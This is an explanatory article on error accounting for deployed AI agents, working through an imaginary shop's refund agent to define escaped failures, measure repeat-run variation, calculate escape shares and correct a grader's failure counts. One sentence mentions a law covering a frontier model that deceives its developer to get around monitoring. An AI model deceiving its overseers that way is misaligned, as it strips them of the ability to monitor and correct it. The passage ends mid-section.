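# Error accounting for deployed AI systems: escaped failures, repeat-run variation and severity weighting

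## What counts as a failure, an escape and an incident

Error accounting means recording how often a deployed AI system fails, how many of those failures its tests missed, how much its results change when it repeats a task, and how much harm each failure does or could do. Much of its vocabulary comes from software testing and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have kept failure records for decades. AI agents have made error accounting more important because they can make wrong payments as well as give wrong answers. An agent is a language model that can operate tools, such as an order database or a payment system, over several steps.

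An imaginary online shop has a customer-service agent that handles 100,000 cases a month. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and close accounts without an employee's prior approval. Agents like this are ordinary products. On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services announced agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

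### One wrong refund

A customer places an order for ten items totaling $400. One of them, a $40 lamp, arrives broken, and the customer asks for a refund. The shop's written policy is to refund only damaged items. The agent looks up the order, uses the order total instead of the lamp's price, and instructs the payment system to refund $400.

Engineers have had standard words for the stages of such a mishap since 2004, when Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set them out. A *failure* in their scheme is the event in which the delivered service departs from the correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the presumed cause of the error. The wrong number in the agent's working notes is an error. If the agent had checked it against the price of the lamp before acting,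 nothing would have come of it. Once the $400 instruction goes out, the agent has failed. (In everyday phrases such as "error rate", the word "error" means a failure.)

For accounting purposes, a failure is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not anyone notices or is harmed. Avižienis and colleagues also count cases in which the specification itself was inadequate, and an agent that talks to the public will encounter many of these. If the shop's policy had no rule for orders with several items, two reviewers could disagree about the lamp and both have reasonable arguments. The sensible course is to log a gap in the requirements, write the missing rule and count breaches from then on. Otherwise the failure count will depend on who is reviewing that month.

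Suppose the shop's test suite contained only single-item orders. For those, the order total equals the item price, so no test could have exposed the mistake. The lamp refund is then an *escaped failure*, meaning a failure that pre-release evaluation did not catch and that occurred in real use. A failure that testers found and managers accepted is a known failure, not an escape.

*Defect Escape Analysis* (Vandermark 2003), a guide from IBM's software group, defined an escape as a defect that the test teams missed and customers found. The requirement that customers find it fits agents badly, because a customer who has received $360 too much has little reason to complain. A missed failure is still an escape even if nobody has found it, although the team cannot count it directly.

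Vandermark advised teams to remove duplicates and user errors before analysing escapes, but both rules need care here. If the agent makes the lamp mistake 120 times in a month, the shop has one failure *type* and 120 failed cases. Counting types shows what the tests missed and is used to calculate the escape share, the fraction of all known types that turned up only in production. The production failure rate is based on the number of failed cases, so it can't be calculated correctly if duplicates are deleted. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" has not made a user error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses that pair of phrases as an example of rewording that an agent should handle.

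An *incident* is a recorded event in which a failure caused harm or passed a stated threshold of concern. The overpayment cost the shop $360, so it is an incident once someone records it. A *near miss* is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The shop would have had a near miss if the same error had happened on a wholesale customer's $90,000 order and a clerk had stopped the transfer in time. If the agent tells the customer that the black lamp was grey, that is a failure but probably not an incident or a near miss.

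Definitions of "incident" vary outside the company. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly do so. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts both harm and near harm as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these usages with recent laws. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by realised harm, such as death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 also covers one kind of event that need not involve harm, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

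A $360 refund is far below any of these legal thresholds, so the shop has to write its own rule, for instance that every loss of money and every account closure the customer did not request counts. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A company can avoid having to decide by keeping one entry per affected case and giving entries of the same type a shared label, so that it can count either way.

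### Where software's bookkeeping breaks down

A conventional bug usually recurs whenever the same conditions do. If refund code reads the wrong column for multi-item orders, it does so on every one, so a single test exposes the bug, and the same test keeps passing after the repair. An agent may make the equivalent mistake on two such orders in a hundred. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a test of an agent can pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the system.

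Suppose the shop receives 6,000 refund requests a month on multi-item orders, and the agent gets 2% of them, or 120, wrong. A tester who runs one such order once has a 98% chance of seeing it pass. If the tester runs it 20 times and the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 pass (known as pass^k, here with k equal to 20) is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so even a diligent tester would probably approve the agent. The shop should therefore record the failure as "about 2% of multi-item refund requests" rather than "bug, open" or "bug, fixed". A new prompt that cuts the rate to 0.5% is a real repair, but it still leaves 30 wrong refunds a month.

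Ordinary software also fails intermittently, so agents differ from it in degree. Avižienis and colleagues observed that most of the faults remaining in large, complex programs are "elusive", meaning that they surface only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. Timing bugs are a familiar example, and an agent's failures can look similar. But in ordinary software the elusive faults are those left after testing has removed the easy ones, whereas an agent can fail intermittently on a common request.

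Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model generates text by drawing each fragment at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely choice. Runs still vary at temperature zero, although that setting should remove the element of chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the spread between identical runs of coding agents never shrank at temperature zero and sometimes grew. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which explains that servers process requests from many users in batches whose size changes with the load. The batch size can alter the order of the arithmetic and hence its rounding, which is occasionally enough to change the word the model produces. The shop's agent could therefore treat the same customer differently at busy and quiet hours.

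Outputs can differ and still be correct, though. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the same code at temperature zero, and every version was correct. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Across repeated runs, the models mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1). The values they passed to those tools were less similar (0.69), and their final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

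When the sequence of tools stayed the same, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it varied. Variation in the values had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign. The values that varied in those tasks were mostly search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages. Variation in the values would not be benign at the shop, because the value in a refund is the amount of money.

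The refund amount has a right answer, but many of a service agent's decisions, such as how to word an apology or whether to give a loyal customer a goodwill credit, have a range of acceptable ones. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", and add that it can depend on who is asking. At 100,000 cases a month, the judge of each output will often be a *grader*, a model or program that labels outputs as failed or acceptable. Graders make mistakes, so a failure count based on their labels is an estimate.

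The system also keeps changing after its tests are over. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering. It reversed the decision on April 7.
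- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to make idle sessions quicker to resume, and the change had a bug. After a session had sat idle for an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn instead of just once. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line capping the length of replies to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's own. It removed the line on April 20.

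The bug and the prompt line were both escapes. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product. The prompt line went through weeks of testing without a visible loss of quality, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop. The change to the reasoning default differs because Anthropic had already seen slightly worse results in its own tests and judged the gain in speed to be worth it, though customers disagreed. The company also found the early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback, as one would expect when a product already fails intermittently.

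Customers' requests also change. If a holiday sale doubles the number of multi-item refund requests, the shop will pay out 240 wrong refunds instead of 120, even though the agent and its 2% rate haven't changed.

### What to write down

A usable record has to allow for all this. Eight fields cover most of it, and the lamp refund fills them as follows.

| Field | What goes in | The lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
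| Version | Model, prompt, settings and tools in use at the time | May model release, prompt 41, refund tool 2.3 |
| Task | The kind of case, narrow enough to group like with like | Refund for a damaged item, multi-item order |
| Action taken | What the agent did, and what it should have done | Refunded $400; the customer was owed $40 |
| Exposure | How many comparable cases the agent handled in the period | 6,000 in May |
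| Noticed by | A monitor, an employee, a customer or an auditor | An accountant reconciling the month's payments |
| Time to discovery | From the occurrence to the moment someone noticed | 19 days |
| Actual harm | Loss or injury that occurred | $360 |
| Possible harm | The worst that the same failure could plausibly have done | $90,000, on a wholesale order |

A record that listed only the model's name under "version" would not have helped in the Claude Code case. Vandermark also logged the version that introduced a defect separately from the version in which a customer reported it, since the two often differ.

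Exposure is easy to forget because it describes the cases in which nothing went wrong. Without it, nobody can tell whether 240 wrong refunds in December reflect a worse agent or a busier month.

The fields on discovery show how well the company's alarms work. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some failures trip no alarm. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a system that relied on a customer-profile service. When that service began to time out, the system fell back on old or default values in the correct format and went on approving requests with full confidence. The logs showed no failures, and engineers could find the wrong approvals only by matching the periods when the service was slow against shifts in the decisions. Pandey reports that other failures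 of this sort took from several days to several weeks to detect. These are one practitioner's accounts of unnamed systems, so they show that such *silent failures* happen but not how common they are.

Dates are often guesses, especially the date a silent failure began. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template with a start date, a detection date and an end date, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. The shop could copy this. It should also keep the agent's *trajectory* with each entry, the full sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results, because Huo and colleagues find that many failures are visible nowhere else. Trajectories contain customers' personal data, so the shop needs a rule on how long to keep them.

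Possible harm is the most subjective of the eight fields, but it is the only one that distinguishes the near miss on the wholesale order from a trivial slip, because neither caused any actual harm. Grading harm on a scale is a separate problem.

### Three questions in one error rate

Suppose the shop tries two agents, and its dashboard shows the same failure rate for both, 1% of cases or 1,000 a month. All of the first agent's failures are misquoted delivery dates, a weakness that testers had found and managers had accepted. The second agent misquotes 990 delivery dates and closes ten accounts that customers wanted to keep, which it had never done in testing.

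The rate and severity of failures measure how well the agent performs. The number of failures that testing missed measures how well the tests work, so it should affect how much the shop trusts the next set of test results. Each measure also calls for a different response. A high failure rate is a reason to improve the prompt or change the model, while a run of escapes is a reason to repair the test suite. Ten wrongly closed accounts may be reason enough to require an employee's approval for closures, however rare such errors are.

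Rabanser and colleagues built this separation into their measurements. Their harm score covers only the tasks in which an agent broke a constraint, so that many clean runs can't mask a severe violation. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In their tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A shop that moves to a more capable model may well see fewer failures overall, but it would have to count the account closures separately to know whether those had become rarer.

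## Calculating the escaped-failure rate

"Escaped-failure rate" can mean either the fraction of known failure types that testing missed or the fraction of real cases that go wrong. The online shop needs both rates, because each can change while the other stays the same.

### Two formulas

The fraction of missed types comes from a software measure called *defect removal efficiency*, the percentage of known defects that a team removes before release. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, writes that IBM developed it in the early 1970s to compare code inspections with testing. (Capers Jones worked at IBM in that decade and became a leading advocate of the measure. His dates vary: Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, has top companies using it since the 1960s.)

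To calculate the share of bugs it caught before release, a team adds those bugs to the ones users reported in the first 90 days, then divides the pre-release number by the total. In Jones's example, 95 bugs before release and 5 afterwards give 95%. The IBM guide by Vandermark uses the same fraction but starts counting at the test cycle, after development is complete. Jones counts from the requirements stage, so his rule gives a higher percentage for the same product.

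The *escape share* is the other part of the same total:

Escape share = types found only in production ÷ (types found before release + types found only in production)

If a team applies the same counting rules to both measures, they add up to 100%. The *production failure rate* needs a different kind of count:

Production failure rate = failed cases ÷ all cases handled in the same period

Suppose the shop's testers found 180 failure types before release and the team repaired them all. Over the next three months, the agent handled 300,000 cases and produced 20 failure types that the tests had missed. The escape share is 20 of the 200 types found in total, or 10%. Those 20 types caused 400 failed cases, so the production failure rate is 400 ÷ 300,000, or 1.33 per 1,000. The lamp mistake, at 120 wrong refunds a month, accounts for 360 of the 400 failed cases, and the other 19 types account for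 the remaining 40.

Any known failures that managers had accepted would count toward the production failure rate but not toward the 20 escapes. Neither figure includes unnoticed failures, which need a separate estimate.

Suppose the testers had worked harder before release and found 200 more types of failure, all trivial ones that real customers never trigger, such as a garbled greeting when the customer's name is 300 letters long.

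| | Original testing | With 200 trivial finds |
|---|---|---|
| Types found before release | 180 | 380 |
| Types found only in production | 20 | 20 |
| Escape share | 10% | 5% |
| Failed cases | 400 | 400 |
| Cases handled | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Production failure rate | 1.33 per 1,000 | 1.33 per 1,000 |

The escape share has halved, although customers have received the same service. The formula counts every failure found before release as one that testing kept from customers, but some would never have reached a customer anyway.

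Trivial finds have distorted real figures too. Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests*, looked for defects in five Java projects, four of them from a telecommunications company. Automated tools that scan code without running it found 585 of the 769 defects, a removal efficiency of 76%. Tests found 32, or 4%. But 501 of the tools' finds affected only how easy the code was to maintain, for example a variable that the program never used. Of the 63 defects that crashed the program or made it give wrong results, tests found 25 and the tools found 12. (Reviews by developers, which covered only one project, found the other 26.)

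The usual remedy is to leave minor and cosmetic defects out of the calculation, as *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of RIT course slides, recommends. The remaining counts are smaller, so the slides also advise printing the raw counts beside any percentage. With nine types found in testing and one in production, the escape share is also 10%, but finding one more in production would raise it to 18%. In the shop's case, one more would raise it only to 10.4%.

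The shop would do better to compare its 90% with the results for its own earlier releases than with an industry average. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, puts the American average at about 85% and calls 95% a minimum professional standard, which would place the shop in between. However, in Developsense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, the software tester Michael Bolton compared slides of national averages from talks Jones gave between 2000 and 2013. He found every number unchanged, although several of the talks promised the state of the art for that year.

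### Counting rules that change the answer

The shop has to decide which failures count as the same type. If it split the lamp mistake into five types by the number of items in the order, it would have 24 escapes instead of 20 and an escape share of 11.8%. A workable rule is to count failures as one type if they share a cause, meaning that a single repair would fix them all. The shop must apply this rule the same way before and after release.

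Counting failed cases avoids this problem, but the number depends on traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29 the company made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, and in the worst hour on August 31 the bug affected 16%. Its production rate rose twentyfold while the type of failure stayed the same.

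Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too, and about 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Counting only messages would have underestimated how many people had a bad experience. If the shop's failures also cluster by customer, it should count affected customers as well as cases.

The shop should merge duplicate reports of the same failure but count repeated failures separately. If a customer writes twice about one refund and an accountant then reports it too, only one case has failed.

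The escape share depends heavily on how long the shop keeps counting. Jones counts for 90 days. He notes that the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects data from many companies, counts for 30, and that only about 20% of the bugs reported in 90 days are reported in the first 30. If the shop's escapes surfaced at that pace, it would know of four after 30 days and would report an escape share of 4 ÷ 184, or 2.2%, instead of 10%.

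Even a long window can end before most of the use happens. Managers at one of Bolton's clients tracked escapes for six months after each release, but corporate customers typically took about a year to try a new version and up to two years to adopt it fully. The bug reports arrived long after the managers had stopped counting.

A hosted agent is available to all customers from the first day, which removes that delay. The shop should still choose its window by the number of cases as well as the number of days. In 300,000 cases, a failure that affects one case in 100,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once, but one that affects one case in a million has only a 26% chance. A window from May to July will also miss failures that occur only during the Christmas rush.

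Some failures occur inside the window but are found only after it closes. Suppose an audit in the sixth month finds five more types of failure that caused wrong refunds in the first three months. The escape share for that release rises to 25 ÷ 205, or 12%, even though the agent's behavior in those months has not changed. Each failure should be counted in the period in which it happened, and each published share should have a date, such as "10%, as known after 90 days". Vandermark's rule of comparing releases at the same age then keeps an old release from looking worse than a new one just because there has been more time to find its failures.

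The delay in discovering failures is worth reporting separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record defects in research work done by AI and publish the time to discovery at each level of severity. The shop could do the same for errors in its refunds and account closures.

When a model is updated, evaluators have to decide whether to restart the count. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude, and they failed in different ways. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data. One database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4, then failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a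 single failure.

The shop should treat any change to the model, prompt or tools as a new version, and count failure types, failed cases and cases handled separately for each version. Including failure types found in earlier versions makes the escape share look lower than it is. If testing finds 30 types in the new version and production reveals 20 more, the escape share is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Including the previous version's 180 types would lower it to 20 ÷ 230, or 8.7%.

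Repairs can also cause escapes. In the same month as the routing bug, Anthropic removed a workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. An escape like that counts against the version that contained the repair.

The most contentious choice is whether to exclude failures that testers could not reasonably have found. O'Reilly's *Avoiding the Dreaded "Test Escape"*, an excerpt from a handbook for test managers, counts only the bugs that testers "could reasonably have detected", which excludes those that appear only with unusual hardware or obscure operations. This rule is fair to testers and directs attention to gaps they can close. Vandermark also accepts that some defects cost too much to find, but adds that an unusual setup may be worth testing if an important customer uses it.

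People decide what was reasonable afterwards, often when their own work is under review. If the shop excused six of its 20 escapes, its share would fall from 10% to 7.2% (14 ÷ 194). It can publish both figures side by side, with a written reason for each exclusion. The failed cases must stay in the production failure rate, because a customer whose account the agent closed is harmed just as much if the failure was hard to predict.

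### Twenty-two escapes from one agent

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of escaped failures in one system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and alerts through messaging apps. Wu, the owner, develops and runs it with help from Claude. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules every day. Over eight weeks in April, May and June, 22 incidents got past these checks and continued for a time while every automated indicator showed the system working normally.

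The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file whose name triggered a special mode in the surrounding software. In that mode, the agent answered every message with a fixed code, which another component deleted before delivery, so the owner received nothing. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external drive. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked as if nothing was wrong.

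In another incident, a badly encoded character made a request fail, and the error messages ended up among the notes that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. No alarm went off because every component had worked as designed.

People reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures, often because a digest looked thin or a message had not arrived. Unit tests detected almost none, but the sample includes only silent incidents, and a failure detected by a test would not have become one. For the same reason, the 22 incidents cannot be used to calculate the share of all failures that escaped.

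Partway through, Wu audited the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks already in place could have caught them. The checks could have prevented none of the incidents and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the cause lay in an aspect of the system that nobody had thought to check. Under the handbook's rule about what testers could reasonably have found, a team might excuse most of these incidents and report an excellent escape share for a system that kept failing.

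The checks that Wu added after each incident did much better. For 13 of the 15 incidents (87%), they would stop at least half of the failures of the same class.

A prevention figure near 0% was almost certain, because the sample included only incidents that the automated defences had missed for a while and so excluded any successes of the governance checks. The 87% is mainly a judgement by the people who wrote the checks, although Wu also recreated ten known incidents, and the checks caught them all after some additions.

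The study covers one system, and no independent annotators classified the incidents. It includes only failures that someone eventually found, so it may miss those that went unnoticed longest. Wu also concedes that an unusually attentive owner may have raised the 70% figure. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have a steady run of escaped failures, but the percentages may not hold for a customer-service agent.

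### Turning an escape into a regression test

A *regression test* checks that something that worked before a change still works after it. Teams often build these tests from escaped failures, and OpenAI has also based evaluations on incidents. The lamp refund example shows how to build one.

The shop starts from the stored trajectory, removes the customer's personal details and recreates the order in a test environment. It then sets a pass criterion that two experts would independently apply the same way, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises. In this case, the agent passes if the payment records show a refund of exactly $40. The shop checks the records rather than the agent's message to the customer because the agent could write "$40" and send $400. Anthropic also warns against prescribing the order in which an agent uses its tools, since agents often find valid approaches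 that the test's designer did not foresee. Finally, an employee enters a correct refund by hand to confirm that the test accepts it.

A single order is a poor test, though. Vandermark told IBM's teams to prevent the whole class of problem, since the particular defect should already have a fix. The shop could write 50 variants with different numbers of items, prices, discounts and ways of describing the damage. Some should be orders in which everything arrived broken and a full refund is correct, because otherwise an agent that always refunded just one item would pass.

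The shop can then grade the 50 variants as a group. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) points out that one failed case reveals little about a system whose outputs vary, while an average over the whole test suite hides which behaviour got worse. It favours grading groups of related cases, called slices. The test fails if the agent's score on any slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. The paper's method for forming slices automatically has so far been tested on coding agents, but an employee who knows the refund policy could group the shop's cases by hand.

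Before relying on the new test, the shop should run it on the old version and confirm that it fails. Wu found 67 governance checks that had passed for months because a software mistake made them run an empty command. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which still passed. The old agent fails 2% of the time, so the shop needs 149 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After the repair, 149 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is now below 2%. The shop would need 598 to show that it is below 0.5%.

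Having a language model write the tests saves work, but the tests may treat existing faults as correct behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted 60,780 faults in 145 software changes and had models generate tests for the faulty code. For between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults, the models produced tests that would fail if a programmer corrected the fault. This happens because the generators treat the code as correct and rewrite or discard any test that conflicts with it. A model that drafted tests from the shop's logs could likewise enter $400 as the correct refund for the lamp, so an employee should confirm every expected amount.

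The finished test joins a fixed suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a suite whenever a company changes the model, the prompt templates, how the system retrieves documents, or a large part of the documents. The shop should also rerun it whenever the refund tool changes.

Passing the suite is weak evidence about new failures, because the shop chose the cases after seeing them fail and then adjusted the agent until they passed. If the shop turns all 20 escapes into tests and the next version passes every one, it has learned that 20 old problems have probably not returned. The next version's escapes will be failures that its tests did not catch, and a perfect score on the old failures gives no estimate of how many there will be. Anthropic expects a regression suite to pass almost every time and treats a drop as a sign that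 something has broken.

A narrow test can miss the same mistake in a new place. Wu fixed a script that was missing the line needed to load a software component, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu eventually wrote scanners that searched all the code for known kinds of mistake, and none of the mistakes they covered had come back by the end of the study.

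Finding new kinds of failure still requires someone to read cases that no test covers. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed, and these sessions kept finding more than the automated checks did. At 100,000 cases a month, the shop's employees can read only a small sample, so they need a way to estimate how many failures the unread cases contain.

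## Estimating the failures nobody has reported

The online shop knows of 400 failed cases in three months, or 1.33 per 1,000, because somebody noticed each of them. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) reviewed 36 AI incidents documented in court papers, regulatory filings and other public records, and classed 53% of them as silent. One of Bajaj's examples is an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow. All 36 incidents became public, so the 53% leaves out any failures that nobody ever noticed. A team can still estimate how many of those there are.

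### Correcting a grader's count

Suppose the shop draws 2,000 cases at random from one month's 100,000 and has a language model grade them. The grader flags 60, or 3%. The draw has to be random, because if employees picked the longest conversations or the angriest customers, the 3% would describe only those cases.

The grader makes two kinds of mistake, so 3% is not yet a failure rate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, it misses one failure in five and raises a false alarm on one acceptable output in a hundred. The flagged cases are therefore a mixture:

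Flagged share = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen formula*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

Failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop this is 0.02 ÷ 0.79, or about 2.5%. That means about 51 of the 2,000 cases failed, and the grader caught about 40 of them and added about 20 false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI graders, but they call a correct answer the "positive" result, so anyone using their version to count failures has to swap sensitivity and specificity. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula directly for a failure rate, provided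 the grader is more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable output.

A failure rate of 2.5% is 25 per 1,000, about 19 times the reported rate of 1.33 per 1,000. Some of the unreported failures are probably harmless, because the grader flags every broken requirement, including a black lamp described as grey, and few customers would write in about that. Employees should read the 60 flagged cases before anyone announces 2,500 hidden failures a month. But even if only one failure in ten mattered, the rate would be 2.5 per 1,000, nearly twice the reported rate.

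The answer depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. With 3% of cases flagged, the corrected failure rate comes out as follows.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.98 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the 2,000 cases are acceptable, so each point of specificity lost adds almost 20 false alarms. At a specificity of 0.97, the grader would flag 60 cases even if the agent had made no mistakes, and the formula estimates zero failures. The shop knows this estimate is wrong because it has a list of real failures.

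At lower specificities the result is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its classifier had a specificity of 0.968, so the paper set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2%. If the shop also sets negative estimates to zero, it should report "too few flags to tell" rather than "no failures".

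### Measuring the grader

To find the two numbers, employees judge a set of cases themselves and compare their verdicts with the grader's. They should judge each case before seeing the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the AI judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. Suppose the shop's employees collect 100 failures, of which the grader flags 80, and 500 acceptable outputs, of which it flags 5. That gives the 0.80 (80/100) and the 0.99 (495/500).

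A handful of labels is not enough for this correction. The same paper estimated specificity for a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

Finding 100 failures takes the most work, because at a rate of 2.5%, employees would have to read about 4,000 random cases. They could take failures from the incident log instead, but the corrected rate would probably be too low. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Logged failures probably break that condition, because somebody noticed them and they are therefore likely to be easier to spot than the rest. A grader tested on them would look more sensitive than it is.

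The two numbers are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the failure rate. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one variance, which in terms of failures is:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a + r² × Se(1 − Se)/f] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the flagged share, n is the number of graded cases, r is the corrected failure rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and a and f are the numbers of acceptable and failed outputs that employees labelled. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the shop's 95% confidence interval is 0.9% to 4.0%, or 900 to 4,000 failed cases a month.

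More than half of that variance comes from the specificity term. Grading all 100,000 cases instead of 2,000 would therefore narrow the interval only to between 1.1% and 3.5%. Having employees check another 1,500 acceptable outputs would help about as much, narrowing it to between 1.5% and 3.8% if the specificity stayed at 0.99.

If failures cluster by customer, the true interval is wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounted for clustering by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redrew whole papers at random, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and recalculated the rate. It then took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The shop could redraw whole customers in the same way.

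Using the grader may be no better than checking cases by hand. If employees checked 600 random cases and found 15 failures, they would also estimate 2.5%, with an interval of 1.5% to 4.1%, slightly narrower than the grader's. The grader saves labour only if the shop can reuse the same calibration next month.

Reusing a judge's calibration is risky when the agent changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. For biology, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen fraction) was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator about elevenfold. When Fiedler applied a calibration from one model to both, one biology comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

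The same could happen at the shop. Suppose a new agent fails in 3.5% of cases, up from 2.5%, but its explanations are so fluent that the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The grader would flag 2.7% of cases, which the old calibration would correct to 2.2%, so the shop would record an improvement. After any change to the agent, the shop should label a fresh set of cases or use *prediction-powered inference*. This method starts from the failure rate that employees found by hand and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's flag rates on the labelled and unlabelled cases. Fiedler found that a version of it worked better with weak judges than the Rogan-Gladen formula did, though it needs labels for each agent.

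No correction can help if the grader never flags anything, because putting a flagged share of zero into the formula gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate reported no failures in 100 computer-generated test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

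The model that graded the conversations had flagged many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under tone of voice. The gate didn't use those scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. The shop should therefore test the whole chain from the grader to the dashboard. As with the regression tests, the grader should see the order and the payment record as well as the chat.

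Employees miss failures too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations separately. One reported 15 defects and the other reported 9, including 8 that both found. Of the 8 defects that only one person reported, 7 turned out to be real defects that the other had missed.

### Comparing two searches

The overlap between two incomplete lists provides an estimate of how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second batch. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the tagged share of the second batch should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's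 list as a catch.

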